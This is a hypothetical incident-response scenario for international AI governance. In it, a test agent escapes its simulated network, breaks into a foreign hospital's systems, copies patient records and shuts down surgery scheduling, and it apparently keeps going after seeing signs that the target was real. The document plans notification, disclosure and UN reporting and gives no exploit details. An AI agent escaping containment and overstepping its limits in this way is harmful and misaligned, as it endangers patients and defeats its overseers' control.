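Suppose that in February 2027 an AI company is testing an agent meant to attack a simulated network. A configuration mistake lets the agent reach the internet. It uses an unknown flaw in remote-access software to enter a hospital's systems in another country, copies some patient records and shuts down the server that schedules operations. Both countries have contacts in the UN directory, but only the company's country has an AI institute.

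| When | Who tells whom | What they share | What they hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The company stops the agent, then calls the hospital and its own national CERT | That the intruder was a test agent, what it reached and whether it has stopped | Nothing that the hospital needs to restore care |
| By the sixth hour | The company's CERT calls the hospital's CERT | Internet addresses, stolen passwords and signs of entry | Details of the flaw, except from those repairing the hospital's systems |
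| First day | The two governments' diplomatic contacts exchange messages | The company's name, and that no government ordered the intrusion | Technical details that diplomats don't need |
| First two weeks | The company reports the flaw to the software's maker; CERTs warn other users once a fix is ready | The flaw privately at first, then the fix | The working exploit |
| Second to tenth week | The company opens its records to the AI institute or an outside evaluator | The agent's instructions, its actions and the design of the test | Patients' data |
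| 3–4 May 2027 | The evaluator reports to the Global Dialogue | A short public account of the cause and of what would have prevented it | Anything that would help someone repeat the attack |
| The 2027 plenary | The two governments report to the Global Mechanism | How quickly messages arrived and how each government understood its duties | Confidential exchanges, unless both agree to release them |

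CERTs and software companies already handle many incidents roughly as the first four rows describe, apart from the role of the agent. The last three rows are mostly inference. METR has investigated one such incident, but at the company's invitation, and neither UN forum has an agreed procedure for receiving reports of them. The company and the hospital would also have to file any reports their laws require, on separate deadlines.

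The response is most likely to fail in the first hour. The company may not notice that its agent has escaped, in which case the hospital's CERT would start with little more than a suspicious internet address. It would ask the CERT in the country where the address is registered, but that CERT might find only a rented server. An AI contact in the directory could help by asking that country's developers whether any had a test running. If none admitted to one, the hospital's government might spend days suspecting a foreign intelligence service.

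Secrecy causes a different problem in the second week. The AI institute wants the full record of the attack to understand the agent's behaviour, but the record contains the exploit, and many hospitals have not yet installed the fix. The institute can start with the agent's instructions and the design of the test, then get the exploit once the fix is widely installed. This would delay its work a little, but hospitals would not have to rely on the institute to keep the exploit secure.

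By May the evaluator might be able to tell the Dialogue that the agent saw clear signs that the hospital was real and carried on anyway. The Dialogue could then discuss whether developers should monitor such tests live, and the hospital's government could ask for help in securing the AI systems it is buying. Delegates should leave the question of whether the company's government broke a cyber norm to the Mechanism's own plenary, where the two governments could explain what they knew and when.

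If the company refused to open its records, the Dialogue would have no evaluator's report to discuss, and delegates would have to rely on the company's own account. If the agent had belonged to an army, the Dialogue could not take the case. The Mechanism would have to discuss both the agent's behaviour and the government's, with whatever technical experts its members had allowed to attend.
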